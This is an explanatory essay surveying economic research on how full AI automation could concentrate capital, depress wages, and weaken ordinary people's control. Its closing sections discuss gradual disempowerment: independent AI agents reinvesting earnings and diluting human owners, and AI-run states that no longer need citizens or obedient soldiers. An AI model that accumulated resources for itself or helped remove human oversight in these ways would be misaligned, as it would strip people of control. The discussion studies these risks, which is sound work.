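The wealth of a family that lives entirely off its capital grows at a rate equal to the fraction of income it saves times the return it earns. Suppose the average owner earns 12.5 percent a year and reinvests 80 percent of it, so total capital grows by 10 percent a year. A household that earns the same return but reinvests only 48 percent grows by 6 percent. So does one that reinvests 80 percent but earns only 7.5 percent. Treating both rates as continuous, the household's share of all capital after t years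 is

share(t) = share(0) × e^(−(0.10 − 0.06)t)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The share halves every 17 years or so (ln 2 divided by 0.04). Over the same 17 years the household's wealth nearly triples. After a century it is about 400 times as rich as at the start and has less than a fiftieth of its original share. Its members could live very well and still own almost none of the economy.

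Wealth would concentrate more slowly if the gap in growth rates were smaller. The richest 1 percent of American households now hold just under a third of all household wealth. If their wealth grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, those same families would hold half of the total after 37 years and 90 percent after about 146. With a gap of 4 points, they would reach those shares after 18 and 73 years.

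Trammell and Patel expect such gaps to last because the rich have historically saved more and can buy into private companies that ordinary savers cannot reach. But the biggest savers need not start out rich. In Patel's 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell argued that some people lose interest in extra wealth and spend it, while others always want more of what capital can produce, so they save more and in the long run hold most of the wealth. Imas replied that if people do generally lose interest in extra wealth, returns will fall and even the rich will have less reason to invest.

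### Why saving from wages would stop renewing ownership

Life-cycle saving transfers ownership of capital between generations, because each generation of workers buys assets from the old. Sachs and Kotlikoff worried about the effect on the total stock of capital when wages can no longer pay for these purchases, while Trammell and Patel are interested in the effect on its distribution.

Wages could stop buying a meaningful share of the economy's capital well before they disappeared. Suppose a worker saves $10,000 this year and her daughter saves the same amount 30 years later. If total capital grows by 10 percent a year in between, the daughter's $10,000 buys a share about one seventeenth the size of her mother's. If wages and saving also grew by 3 percent a year, the daughter's share would be only about one seventh as large. She might retire comfortably, but saving from wages would no longer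 do much to change who owns capital.

Trammell and Patel note that successful founders and their early employees currently hold back the growth of old fortunes. They expect this turnover in wealth to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which their owners can leave to their children.

They make the same argument about countries. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, largely by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. When labor adds little to production, they can no longer catch up this way, and a country's income depends roughly on the capital per person it had at the start. Oil and minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own a large part of those in poor countries.

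### Inheritance and the fortune a family cannot earn back

Under full automation, people could hardly build up wealth from work, so nearly all wealth would come from transfers between generations. Economists dispute how much of American wealth comes from such transfers today. According to Trammell and Patel, what a child eventually owned would depend equally on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction of it they passed on. Parents with $2 million who have two children and pass on 80 percent leave each child $800,000. If they have four children, or pass on 40 percent, each child gets $400,000. Children who received less could no longer make up the difference through good schooling or useful contacts.

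Most large bequests come when a parent dies, so if people live longer, heirs could spend most of their lives with little and become extremely rich in their last two or three decades. Trammell and Patel think parents may respond by handing over wealth much earlier.

Great fortunes have often ended because somebody spent them. Heirs who receive nothing can start again by saving from their wages, but in an economy without wages they stay at nothing. A family that spends half its fortune never recovers its old share of capital if what remains grows only as fast as total capital. Even if it grew 1 percentage point a year faster, recovery would take 69 years.

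Owners who saw this coming would try to stop their heirs from spending down the fortune. Trusts can already leave the income from a fortune to descendants who have no right to sell the assets, and Trammell and Patel expect more families to use them. AI systems might be better than human trustees at following instructions for centuries. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American law makes them pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, but a foundation earning 20 percent would still grow by 15 percent.

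Attitudes to risk would also affect which families grow richer over time. An investment might, for example, either gain 60 percent or lose 40 percent each year, with equal odds. On average it gains 10 percent a year. But a gain followed by a loss leaves an investor with 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 of her money, so someone who puts everything into it every year typically loses about 2 percent a year. Someone who keeps about 42 percent of her wealth in it, and the rest in cash, typically gains about 2 percent a year. The 42 percent comes from the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth.

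Trammell and Patel say that if everybody saves the same fraction and has access to the same investments, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. This takes a very long time, and a family must follow the rule through generations of bad years. If the rich also have access to better investments, the eventual owners will come from those who were richest at the transition.

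### How automation thickens the tail of wealth

Trammell and Patel's essay contains almost no mathematics, but *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) had already presented a formal model in which automation concentrates wealth, although it studied the decades since 1980 and not advanced AI. In the model, automation raises the return on wealth, which lets lucky families pull further ahead.

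In the simplest version, each household earns a wage and saves. Its total resources are its assets plus its human wealth. Households choose to have their spending grow at the rate (r − ρ)/σ a year, and their total resources grow at the same rate. Here r is the return on wealth, ρ is impatience (how much less people value spending next year than spending now), and σ is how much they dislike uneven spending over time.

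With nothing else in the model, households would keep saving until r fell to ρ. Better machines would not change the return in the long run, and the model would not determine how wealth is distributed. Moll and colleagues therefore add dissipation shocks. Each year a household has a chance p of losing or spending all its assets, after which it starts again with only its wage. The shocks represent events such as a death that leaves nothing to heirs, an heir who does not care about the next generation, or a business that becomes worthless. Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5 percent, so a family goes about 22 years on average between shocks.

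In the long run, the growth of the surviving families' resources has to balance the assets that the shocks destroy:

(r − ρ)/σ × (K + w/r) = pK

K is all assets, w is all wages, and w/r is the value of wages that continue forever. Dividing both sides by (K + w/r) and multiplying by σ gives

r − ρ = pσα

where α is now the net capital share, rK/(rK + w), which leaves out the income needed to replace worn-out machines. The gap between the return and impatience is therefore proportional to the capital share. Every family began at some point with only its wage, so an economy that uses a lot of capital relative to labor needs people to accumulate quickly, and they do that only if the return is high. Automation raises α, and so it raises r.

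Since (r − ρ)/σ equals pα, a household that has avoided shocks for t years has multiplied its starting resources by e^(pαt). The chance of avoiding shocks for that long is e^(−pt), so the fraction of households with more than x times their starting resources is x^(−1/α), an exact Pareto distribution. Moll and colleagues measure tail inequality by the inverse of the exponent's size, which is α. One household in 100,000 has more than ten times its starting resources when α is 0.2, compared with one in 46 when α is 0.6.

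If all wages are equal, the richest fraction q of households holds q^(1−α) of the total:

| Net capital share | Held by the top 1% | Held by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 50% |

The total includes human wealth, so these figures are not comparable with shares of ordinary household wealth. They show how quickly concentration rises when the capital share is already high.

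The chance of a shock, p, does not appear in the formula for tail inequality. If shocks become rarer, the return falls and families accumulate more slowly, and the two changes cancel. But p does determine how long the same families stay on top, which averages 22 years if p is 4.5 percent a year and 200 years if it is 0.5 percent. Moll and colleagues therefore explain why a few families would own a great deal at any moment, though which families those are would change over time. For the same families to stay on top permanently, as Trammell and Patel expect, shocks have to become very rare, which is why trusts and other ways of binding heirs matter so much to their argument.

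### A test on the automation of routine jobs

The simple model gives a tail inequality of only about 0.2 for the United States, while the actual figure for incomes was 0.54 in 1980. Moll and colleagues get closer by adding investment risk. In the fuller version, the whole economy grows, and only some households can invest in businesses while others hold safe bonds. A run of lucky years then makes some investors much richer. Inequality depends on what Moll and colleagues call the return gap, which is the return on investors' wealth minus both ρ and an allowance for economic growth.

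They then model a case in which automation of routine jobs, such as record-keeping and welding, caused the whole rise in the capital share between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5 to 42.8 percent before depreciation. In the long run the return gap rises from 4 to 5.2 percentage points, and tail income inequality rises from 0.54 to 0.65. This rise in inequality is 70 to 75 percent of the increase that Piketty, Saez and Zucman measured. Most of it comes from faster accumulation, and the rest comes from investors shifting toward riskier assets. Households below the middle of the distribution lose 5 to 10 percent of their income, while incomes at the top thousandth rise by about 55 percent.

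Productivity rises by only about 2 percent in this exercise, which helps explain why so many people lose. Any gain in productivity goes to workers as higher pay or to owners as a higher return. In the textbook model the return always goes back to its old level, so workers eventually receive the whole gain. Here a modest rise in the return uses up the gain, and average wages stay about where they were. A larger gain in productivity could raise both.

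Moll and colleagues distinguish their mechanism from a more familiar one, in which a higher capital share raises inequality because capital is less evenly owned than labor. In 1980 the top 1 percent of earners received about 15 percent of capital income and 8 percent of labor income, so moving one percentage point of national income from labor to capital would have raised their share of all income by only 0.07 points. Their share doubled from 10 to 20 percent by 2012. The first jump in Trammell and Patel's argument works through the familiar mechanism. That jump would be much larger now than in 1980, because ownership is more concentrated and full automation would move far more than one point of income to capital.

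The calibration has weaknesses. Automation was probably not the only cause of the lower labor share, and Moll and colleagues show that higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have thickened the top tail in the same way. The model also compares one long-run state with another, and in models of this type the top of the distribution changes far more slowly than it did in the United States after 1980.

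Capital would concentrate faster if some families consistently earned higher returns than others. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses such lasting differences, rather than shocks that affect everyone alike, to generate the upper tail of its wealth distribution. People in the simulation also spend most of their wages and save most of their capital income. The paper treats near-complete automation as a long-run scenario, not something already under way.

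Moll and colleagues tested their result on a rise in the capital share of about 8 points, so applying it to full automation is an extrapolation. Their model also depends on wages, because a family that loses everything uses its wage to start again. As wages approach zero, families that fall out stay out, and ownership keeps narrowing with no stable end point. This breakdown appears in the formula at α = 1, where any group at the top, however small, holds everything. Greater concentration is plausible, but the bottom rows of the table are not forecasts.

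### What the case rests on

The argument requires the capital share to approach 1, which is a much stronger claim than that it will rise. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) explains the difference using the supply of and demand for capital. Savers keep adding capital only while its yield covers depreciation (the value machines lose each year) plus the 3 to 5 percent that people want for waiting to spend their money. If the yield falls below that level, accumulation stops, and the capital share stops rising at perhaps 60 or 80 percent.

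Whether capital's share of output rises to 100 percent depends on how easily capital can replace labor, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and receives 40 percent of it, so each dollar of capital yields about 13 cents a year before depreciation. Suppose also that people keep accumulating capital as long as it yields more than 8 cents, 5 to cover depreciation and 3 to compensate them for waiting. If the elasticity becomes 2, the yield falls to 8 cents when capital's share reaches about two thirds. Workers still receive a third of output at that point, and some of them still save for retirement. If the elasticity becomes 5, the yield never drops below 10.6 cents, so capital grows without limit and its share approaches 100 percent. In this example, capital grows without limit if the elasticity is above about 2.8.

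Albrecht adds that AI may raise the return needed to keep capital accumulating, because chips lose value quickly. If AI equipment lost 30 percent of its value every year, each dollar of it would have to yield 33 cents a year forever. This probably overstates the problem, since the progress that makes old chips obsolete also lets each saved dollar buy more computing power. Better technology could also raise the yield directly. Still, Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel infer a capital share of 1 from easier substitution without showing that accumulation would not stop before that point.

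Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, find conditions under which the labor share vanishes. The main one is that robots can eventually help make robots cheaply enough for the price of robots to follow the price of machines. Robots then become cheaper relative to people, and one occupation after another is automated. Workers can keep moving to any jobs that machines have not yet reached. But Ray and Mookherjee also assume that very rich people divide their spending among goods in roughly fixed proportions, so demand for the remaining human work grows too slowly to keep up with capital income.

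That assumption about spending is open to question, and Trammell has become more cautious about it. In Patel's interview he said the effect of full automation on the overall capital share is ambiguous in theory. If people quickly get enough of everything machines can make, they may spend most of their money on what they still want from other people, and the labor share could stay high. Trammell still expects it to fall, because machines will keep producing new kinds of goods for people to buy. The main point on which more optimistic economists disagree is whether a preference for human work could hold wages up.

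The case also requires some families to keep saving or earning more than others for generations, without dividing their wealth among many heirs or giving it away. Trammell and Patel explicitly assume that the rich do not become far more philanthropic than they have been. Their prediction is for a world without heavy redistribution, and they favor a global progressive tax on capital to keep it from concentrating this way. The prediction also assumes that courts and governments will keep enforcing the property claims of people whose work nobody needs.

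## The case that wages and ordinary savers would adapt

Trammell and Patel expect a few families to own nearly everything because wages would become too small to buy a meaningful share of capital. Many economists think wages would hold up better than that. People who lose one kind of work can do another, and their pay depends on how much the economy needs that work and how much equipment they have. As long as the pay is decent, young workers can keep saving and buying assets from the old.

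### Cheap machines and scarce people

If AI made medical diagnosis nearly free, clinics could see more patients and would need more nurses to treat them. Work that machines cannot do becomes a bottleneck, so pay for it rises. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how far this effect protects wages. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can do.

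They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do the tasks below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises every year. Output needs all the tasks, so extra work on one makes up poorly for missing work on another. Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 in their simulations. As long as labor is scarce, output is then

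Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the general level of productivity. The table below applies their formulas with A and L both equal to 1, so a wage of 1 is what people would earn if they did everything without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
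|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage with 10 machines per worker | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Wage with 30 machines per worker | 1.0 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 1.0 |

Automation raises the wage at first, because machines take over tasks cheaply and people concentrate on the rest. Eventually people crowd into too few tasks, and the wage falls. Investment delays that fall. With 90 percent of tasks automated, tripling the number of machines raises the wage sixfold. But once machines can do every task, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are.

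Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. If there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be, some always remain for people, and the speed of automation decides the race. With their numbers, wages grow in the long run if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wages fall back to 1 and stay there. The limit is generous because capital in their example can grow by 18 percent a year, much faster than in any rich country today. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labor share shrinks toward zero. (The paper says that it approaches one, but this contradicts its own growth rates.)

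They simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and total wages nearly keep up. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around year 9, after investment catches up.

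One household owns all the capital in these simulations, so lower wages never reduce saving. If the savers were young workers, as Sachs and Kotlikoff assume, investment would be more likely to fall behind automation. Wages would also suffer if something other than labor were scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even at the slow pace of 1 percent a year.

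### Investment and the average wage

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, argue that new technology is likely to raise the average wage, almost whatever form it takes. In the simplest case, workers receive what is left of output after capital has been paid for:

wL = Y − (r + δ)K

Suppose output is 100, capital is 400, savers receive a 5 percent return, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital then costs 40 a year, and workers receive the other 60. A new technology adds 5 to output with the same workers and machines. If the return stays at 5 percent, capital still costs 40, so total wages rise to 65. Firms will also want more machines, but each new machine earns only what it adds to output, so the added machines don't reduce wages.

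The argument depends on the return staying at 5 percent in the long run, as it would in the textbook growth model. If the return instead rose by 1 percentage point, owners would receive another 4 on their 400 of capital, and the workers' gain would shrink from 5 to 1. A rise of 1.25 points would eliminate the gain. In the working version of their article, Caselli and Manning (2017) wrote that they could not see why new technology would raise the return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo later gave a reason. In their model, a higher capital share requires a higher return.

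In an economy with many kinds of goods, Caselli and Manning's result holds if the prices of investment goods, such as machines, do not rise relative to consumer prices. Most data suggest that these relative prices have been falling. Even without this condition, at least one group of workers must gain. All workers gain if they can move freely between occupations, because differences in pay then stay fixed and all wages rise or fall together. Free movement is a reasonable assumption for people choosing a career, but not for older workers with an established occupation, such as a 50-year-old translator.

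The argument also assumes that new technology would not give firms more power to raise prices, and that more capital would not change the techniques firms use. Greater pricing power could lower wages. Acemoglu (2024) points out that more capital reliably raises wages only if firms' techniques stay the same. If cheap capital leads firms to adopt methods that need fewer people, investment might not help workers.

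### Decades of lower pay before a recovery

Caselli and Manning compare economies that have fully adjusted to a technology, which leaves out how long the adjustment takes. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, calculate the path of that adjustment. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while a separate group of capitalists invests in robots and in traditional capital such as buildings. Robots compete with workers, but traditional capital makes both more productive.

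In one of the main simulations, robots gradually become three times as productive and replace workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.5. Capitalists shift their investment to robots, so the stock of traditional capital falls by 4 percent in five years and does not recover until year 14. The wage stays below its starting level until year 20. In the long run it is 24 percent higher, but output is 71 percent higher and the labor share has fallen from 61 to 44 percent.

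Berg and his co-authors then keep some tasks out of reach of robots, which ought to help workers. But in two of three versions the period of low wages lasts four to eight years longer, because displaced workers crowd into the protected tasks. In this second model, the results depend mostly on how easily robots replace people in the other tasks:

| Elasticity between robots and workers | Deepest wage cut | Years before wages recover |
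|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.3% | 27 |
| 5 | 20.6% | 38 |

A favorable combination of other assumptions shortens the wait to 12 years. The wait is 142 years with an elasticity of substitution of 10, and nearly three centuries with an elasticity of 20. Easier substitution also makes the eventual gain larger, but most of that gain goes to the grandchildren of the workers who take the deepest cuts.

Low-skilled workers do much worse if robots replace only them. Their wage falls by 26 to 56 percent in the long run, while the skilled wage rises by 56 to 157 percent. In this version, skilled workers also own the capital.

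Nobody yet knows which elasticity applies to AI. Berg and colleagues had no direct estimates, so they chose a range of values. Their milder results still support the view that workers would keep saving from wages. A life-cycle saver puts aside a fixed fraction of pay, so a 5 percent wage cut reduces retirement savings by about 5 percent.

Ownership would still shift toward capitalists. At the end of the main run, the total stock of robots and other capital is about 2.4 times as large as at the start, while the wage is only 1.24 times as high. A worker who saved the same fraction of her pay would buy about half as large a share of the economy's capital as before.

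### Albrecht's objections to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht concentrates on the period before full automation, when people still earn something from work, and spends little time on the possibility that machines replace people perfectly at everything. Without perfect replacement, the labor share can fall to zero only if capital grows without limit. He doubts that it would, partly because AI chips lose value so quickly.

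Trammell and Patel answer that robots would build robots. Albrecht notes that this could mean capital needs fewer people to run it, faces fewer shortages of energy and materials, costs less to make, or moves more easily to wherever it earns most. Each of these would increase the capital stock, but not necessarily keep it growing forever.

Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel favor. In the earlier example, with output of 100 and wages of 60, if the state takes 20 percent of the return on capital and savers insist on keeping 5 percent, the return before tax has to rise to 6.25 percent. Firms cut back on capital until it earns that much, and workers produce less because they have less equipment.

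If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, wages fall by about 4.8 and the tax raises about 4.5. If it is 2, wages fall by about 4.1, but the capital stock shrinks by nearly a third and the tax raises only 3.4. Workers would be slightly worse off even if the state gave them all the revenue, and their net loss is larger when machines can easily replace people. An international agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still respond to the tax by saving less.

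This is a serious objection to taxing capital during a long transition, but it assumes that savers stop saving as soon as the return drops below a fixed level. Very rich people who value wealth for its own sake might keep saving. The objection also weakens as wages approach zero, because workers then have little pay left to lose. A tax could slow the growth of capital and still leave most people with more to live on.

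### When machines can do every task

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can in principle do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. A person's work is then worth as much as the computing power it saves. If the computing needed to replace an accountant for an hour could produce $12 of value elsewhere, the accountant earns $12 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

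Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and hospitality, which need not. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it too cheaply for a machine to be worth using.

Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to grow with computing power, and the labor share approaches zero, though this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On these figures, four billion workers would perform 4 × 10^25 operations a second, and labor could keep more than half of income until computing power had grown about 40,000-fold, or 15 doublings. If machines needed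 less computing than a brain to do the same work, labor's share would fall sooner.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up an economy without AGI and earn their old wages there. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident in *Discussion*, a published reply. They point out that the argument compares full automation with no automation, while workers today already benefit from partial automation. In Korinek and Suh's formulas, with 10 machines per worker, full automation leads to the same wage as having no machines, which is less than a quarter of the peak wage under partial automation. Restrepo acknowledges that an economy without AGI would also have to compete for land, energy and minerals.

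Most of the arguments for rising wages fail when no task needs people, because people are then no longer scarce. Berg and colleagues find that if robots are perfect substitutes for workers, wages never recover. In their example, the wage settles 13.4 percent below where it started. Caselli and Manning accept that their model does not cover robots identical to people. They suggest that prices would fall to zero along with wages, but do not describe how the economy would get there.

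Full automation also weakens Albrecht's argument about substitution. Restrepo shows that perfect substitution, which Albrecht treats as an extreme case, follows once machines can do all the bottleneck work, even if the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another. Albrecht's argument about accumulation holds up better, because labor's share approaches zero only if computing power keeps growing. Restrepo assumes it will, but Thompson and colleagues doubt this because chips are improving more slowly than they used to.

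Some work might keep its value because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, and Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges. If people always spent 20 percent of their income on things they wanted from other people, workers would receive about 20 percent of all income, and wages would rise as the economy grew. Such spending is the most promising way for wages to keep up after full automation. Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would last even in therapy, since an AI therapist that was always available and knew the patient perfectly might win people over. How much people would choose to spend on human work is unknown, and most of these jobs could go to a few stars.

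### Buying protection in advance

Workers could also prepare for lower wages by saving more while they still can, or by buying shares in AI companies or in a fund that holds the whole stock market. Shares are a hedge because a rise in capital's share of income should raise the value of capital when wages fall. This hedge remains useful under full automation, provided that people buy it beforehand and the law still protects their property.

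The economist Robin Hanson proposes a stronger version in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. An organizer defines the event to insure against, such as labor force participation falling from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years, before a certain date. The organizer splits each share in a global fund into two claims. The first becomes a fund share if the event happens, and the second becomes one if it does not. Workers buy the first, and investors who think the event is unlikely buy the second. The organizer holds the fund shares throughout, so the insurance cannot run out of money.

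Suppose a fund share costs $100 and investors think there is a 5 percent chance that machines will take most jobs. If the fund would be worth the same either way, the first claim, which pays one share if that happens, costs $5. A worker with $5,000 could buy 1,000 claims, which would become $100,000 of the fund if machines took most jobs. The same money would buy only 50 ordinary shares. After Mac, a poster on an online forum, advertised a mock insurance policy against mass unemployment, the question came up of why people shouldn't just buy index funds. The answer is that index funds would have to rise twentyfold to pay as much as the claims.

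The claims would cost more if investors expected the fund to do well in the event. If they expected it to be worth three times as much, the price would be about $14. Hanson suggests reading the price as a forecast of when machines will take most jobs, but here that would imply a chance nearly three times as high as investors believed.

Hanson says he has not yet persuaded anyone to pursue the idea, although many people he knows say they worry a great deal about AI. He thinks people rarely insure against risks that seem remote, and that regulations may prevent the sale of such claims to workers. The Institute for the Future says people who are already anxious about AI may also dislike being reminded of it.

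Cost is probably another reason. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That covers only one year of lost wages. Replacing 20 years of wages, at 3 percent interest, would cost about $4,500 a year, or 15 percent of the worker's pay. Young families have the most future wages to lose and the least money to spend on protection.

The protection might also fail when people needed it. If jobs disappeared over 15 years instead of ten, the event would never officially happen, although workers could sell their claims early if the event began to look likely. *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs*, a forum post on the short-term effects of replacing the typical worker, predicts a financial crisis, in which people might have to sell shares at low prices to pay their bills. AI shares are also risky because the companies people can invest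 in may not be the ones that succeed.

People without savings would need someone else to buy the claims for them. Hanson suggests that technology companies could do this for their employees, and cities for their residents. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes AI displacement insurance, which would give workers who lose their jobs financial support and retraining. Retraining helps only while other work is available.

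## The case that owning capital would not keep people in control

Shares that a worker buys before AI cuts her wages will help her only if other people honor her claim afterward. Companies must pay the dividends, courts must enforce the contract, and the government must leave her account alone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that such institutions serve ordinary people largely because they need those people, and that this need would fade as AI took over the work. They think even the rich could gradually lose power this way, without any AI system trying to seize it.

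### Why firms and states serve people

People exercise some control deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies or refusing to work for an industry they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies and governments need people, which gives people a less visible kind of control. A café chain needs staff, so it has to pay them, and it needs customers, who mostly have money because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to build schools and keep some public goodwill. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders.

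Labor-displacing AI would weaken the control people have as workers and as consumers. A strike achieves nothing if the employer can run without the strikers, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. This could happen without any manager wanting it, because a firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to rivals whose AI decided faster.

Ownership would then be ordinary people's main remaining source of economic influence, and most of them own very little capital. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or public payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as output grows.

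### How owners could lose their hold

A household without wages has to sell its capital if the income from it is too small to live on. Suppose a family has the median American net worth, $215,900, all of it earning 5 percent a year, and spends $40,000 a year. Its money would run out in about six and a half years. At a return of 12.5 percent, the money would last about nine and a half. To live on the income forever, the family would need $800,000 at the lower return or $320,000 at the higher one. Public pensions would make the money last longer, and a boom in share prices would help families that own shares. But whoever buys the family's assets also gets the votes and all the later growth, and the family has no wages to buy the assets back.

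Most families that can afford to keep their shares do not vote them. When a worker's 401(k) holds an index fund, the fund owns the shares, and its manager usually decides how to vote them on directors and mergers. Some large managers now let investors choose a voting policy, but someone with a few hundred dollars in each of 500 companies has little reason to study any of the companies.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, extends the point to all outside investors. Managers know their firm far better than its scattered owners do and care about it more, so owners can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI would widen this gap if it ran companies faster than their owners could follow.

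Governments can also narrow shareholders' rights without touching their dividends. Behar (2026) argues in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* that the current US administration is stripping away the rights that come with a share, including voting for directors, getting information and raising concerns with management. Behar is an interested party because he runs As You Sow, a group that pressures companies through their shareholders.

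Retired shareholders who care about dividends but not votes still depend on the people who control the company. Those people can keep its profits inside the business, pay themselves more, or move the most valuable work into a private firm that index funds cannot buy.

Savers also have some influence today because businesses need their money. Edhan and Hellman study an investor who chooses how much to rely on workers' savings before breakaway, the point at which automation can continue without those savings. Outside money costs extra and a firm's financing takes time to change, so an investor who sees wages shrinking starts to rely less on workers while their savings are still a net benefit. Workers could therefore lose this influence well before breakaway.

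### The aristocracy comparison

The LessWrong essay compares humanity with Europe's landowning aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and political power, and industry needed a great deal of capital. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. According to the essay, this happened because new wealth took forms they did not own, such as factories and railways, and because successful firms often grew out of their own profits, with little need for outside investors. Index funds would not fully solve this problem, because they mostly hold companies that are already large. Investors also cannot tell in advance how much a new business will earn, so they cannot demand all of the gain. The essay argues that in an AI economy, some of that gain would go to independent AI agents, which would reinvest it.

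How quickly this dilutes the original owners depends on how much of the new capital goes to newcomers. Suppose people own everything at first, and newcomers take half of the new capital each time the total doubles. The original owners' share falls by a quarter with each doubling, to 42 percent after three and 6 percent after ten. If capital grows by 10 percent a year, ten doublings take about 73 years. If newcomers take only 1 percent of the new capital, the original owners need 138 doublings, or about 1,000 years, to lose half their share. The essay is correct that even a 1 percent leak is fatal in the long run, but a loss this slow is hardly urgent. The essay also guesses that existing owners now capture less than half of new value, which would make the problem urgent.

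In the Industrial Revolution, however, the newcomers were other people, whereas machines cannot own anything unless the law allows it. This is the main economic objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, people could keep making more of them until the wage barely covered their running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition does not force owners to let an AI keep its earnings, because an owner can leave an AI to run a business unsupervised and still collect the profit. The paper therefore predicts that economic power will concentrate in a few people's hands.

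A comment on the LessWrong essay adds that the aristocrats would have kept their position if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. AI that reliably did what its owners wanted would enrich them in the same way. This is a good answer for people who own a lot of AI, but not for a family that has already sold its shares.

### States that stop needing taxpayers

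Most governments depend on taxing what people earn and spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government funded by AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens and less to lose by ignoring them. If AI also replaced police officers and soldiers, the government would no longer depend on their willingness to obey orders, and it could spot and stop protests early.

Redistribution could deepen this dependence, because people who live on public payments cannot easily oppose the government that pays them. This is a reason to give people assets rather than an allowance, although a government strong enough to stop an allowance might also be able to seize assets.

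Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare such a government with a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine blame incentives. Better schools do not bring in more oil money, so rulers only need to spend enough to get the oil to port. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil states still need people to run ministries and armies and must prepare for the day the oil runs out.

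One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Norway and Congo have similar shares but very different outcomes, so this measure predicts little by itself. Norway has put its oil money into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In Congo, 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, though decades of war and misrule also contributed. Drago and Laine point out that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but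 countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

Autocracies also differ widely in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from an AI-rich autocrat, who could withdraw the welfare later and use surveillance and armed drones to remove the threat of revolt.

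The evidence from oil states supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. Oil money seems to do the most harm where institutions were already weak when it arrived. In established democracies, the main danger would be AI weakening elections, courts and the press, which oil did not do in Norway.

### What the concentration argument takes for granted

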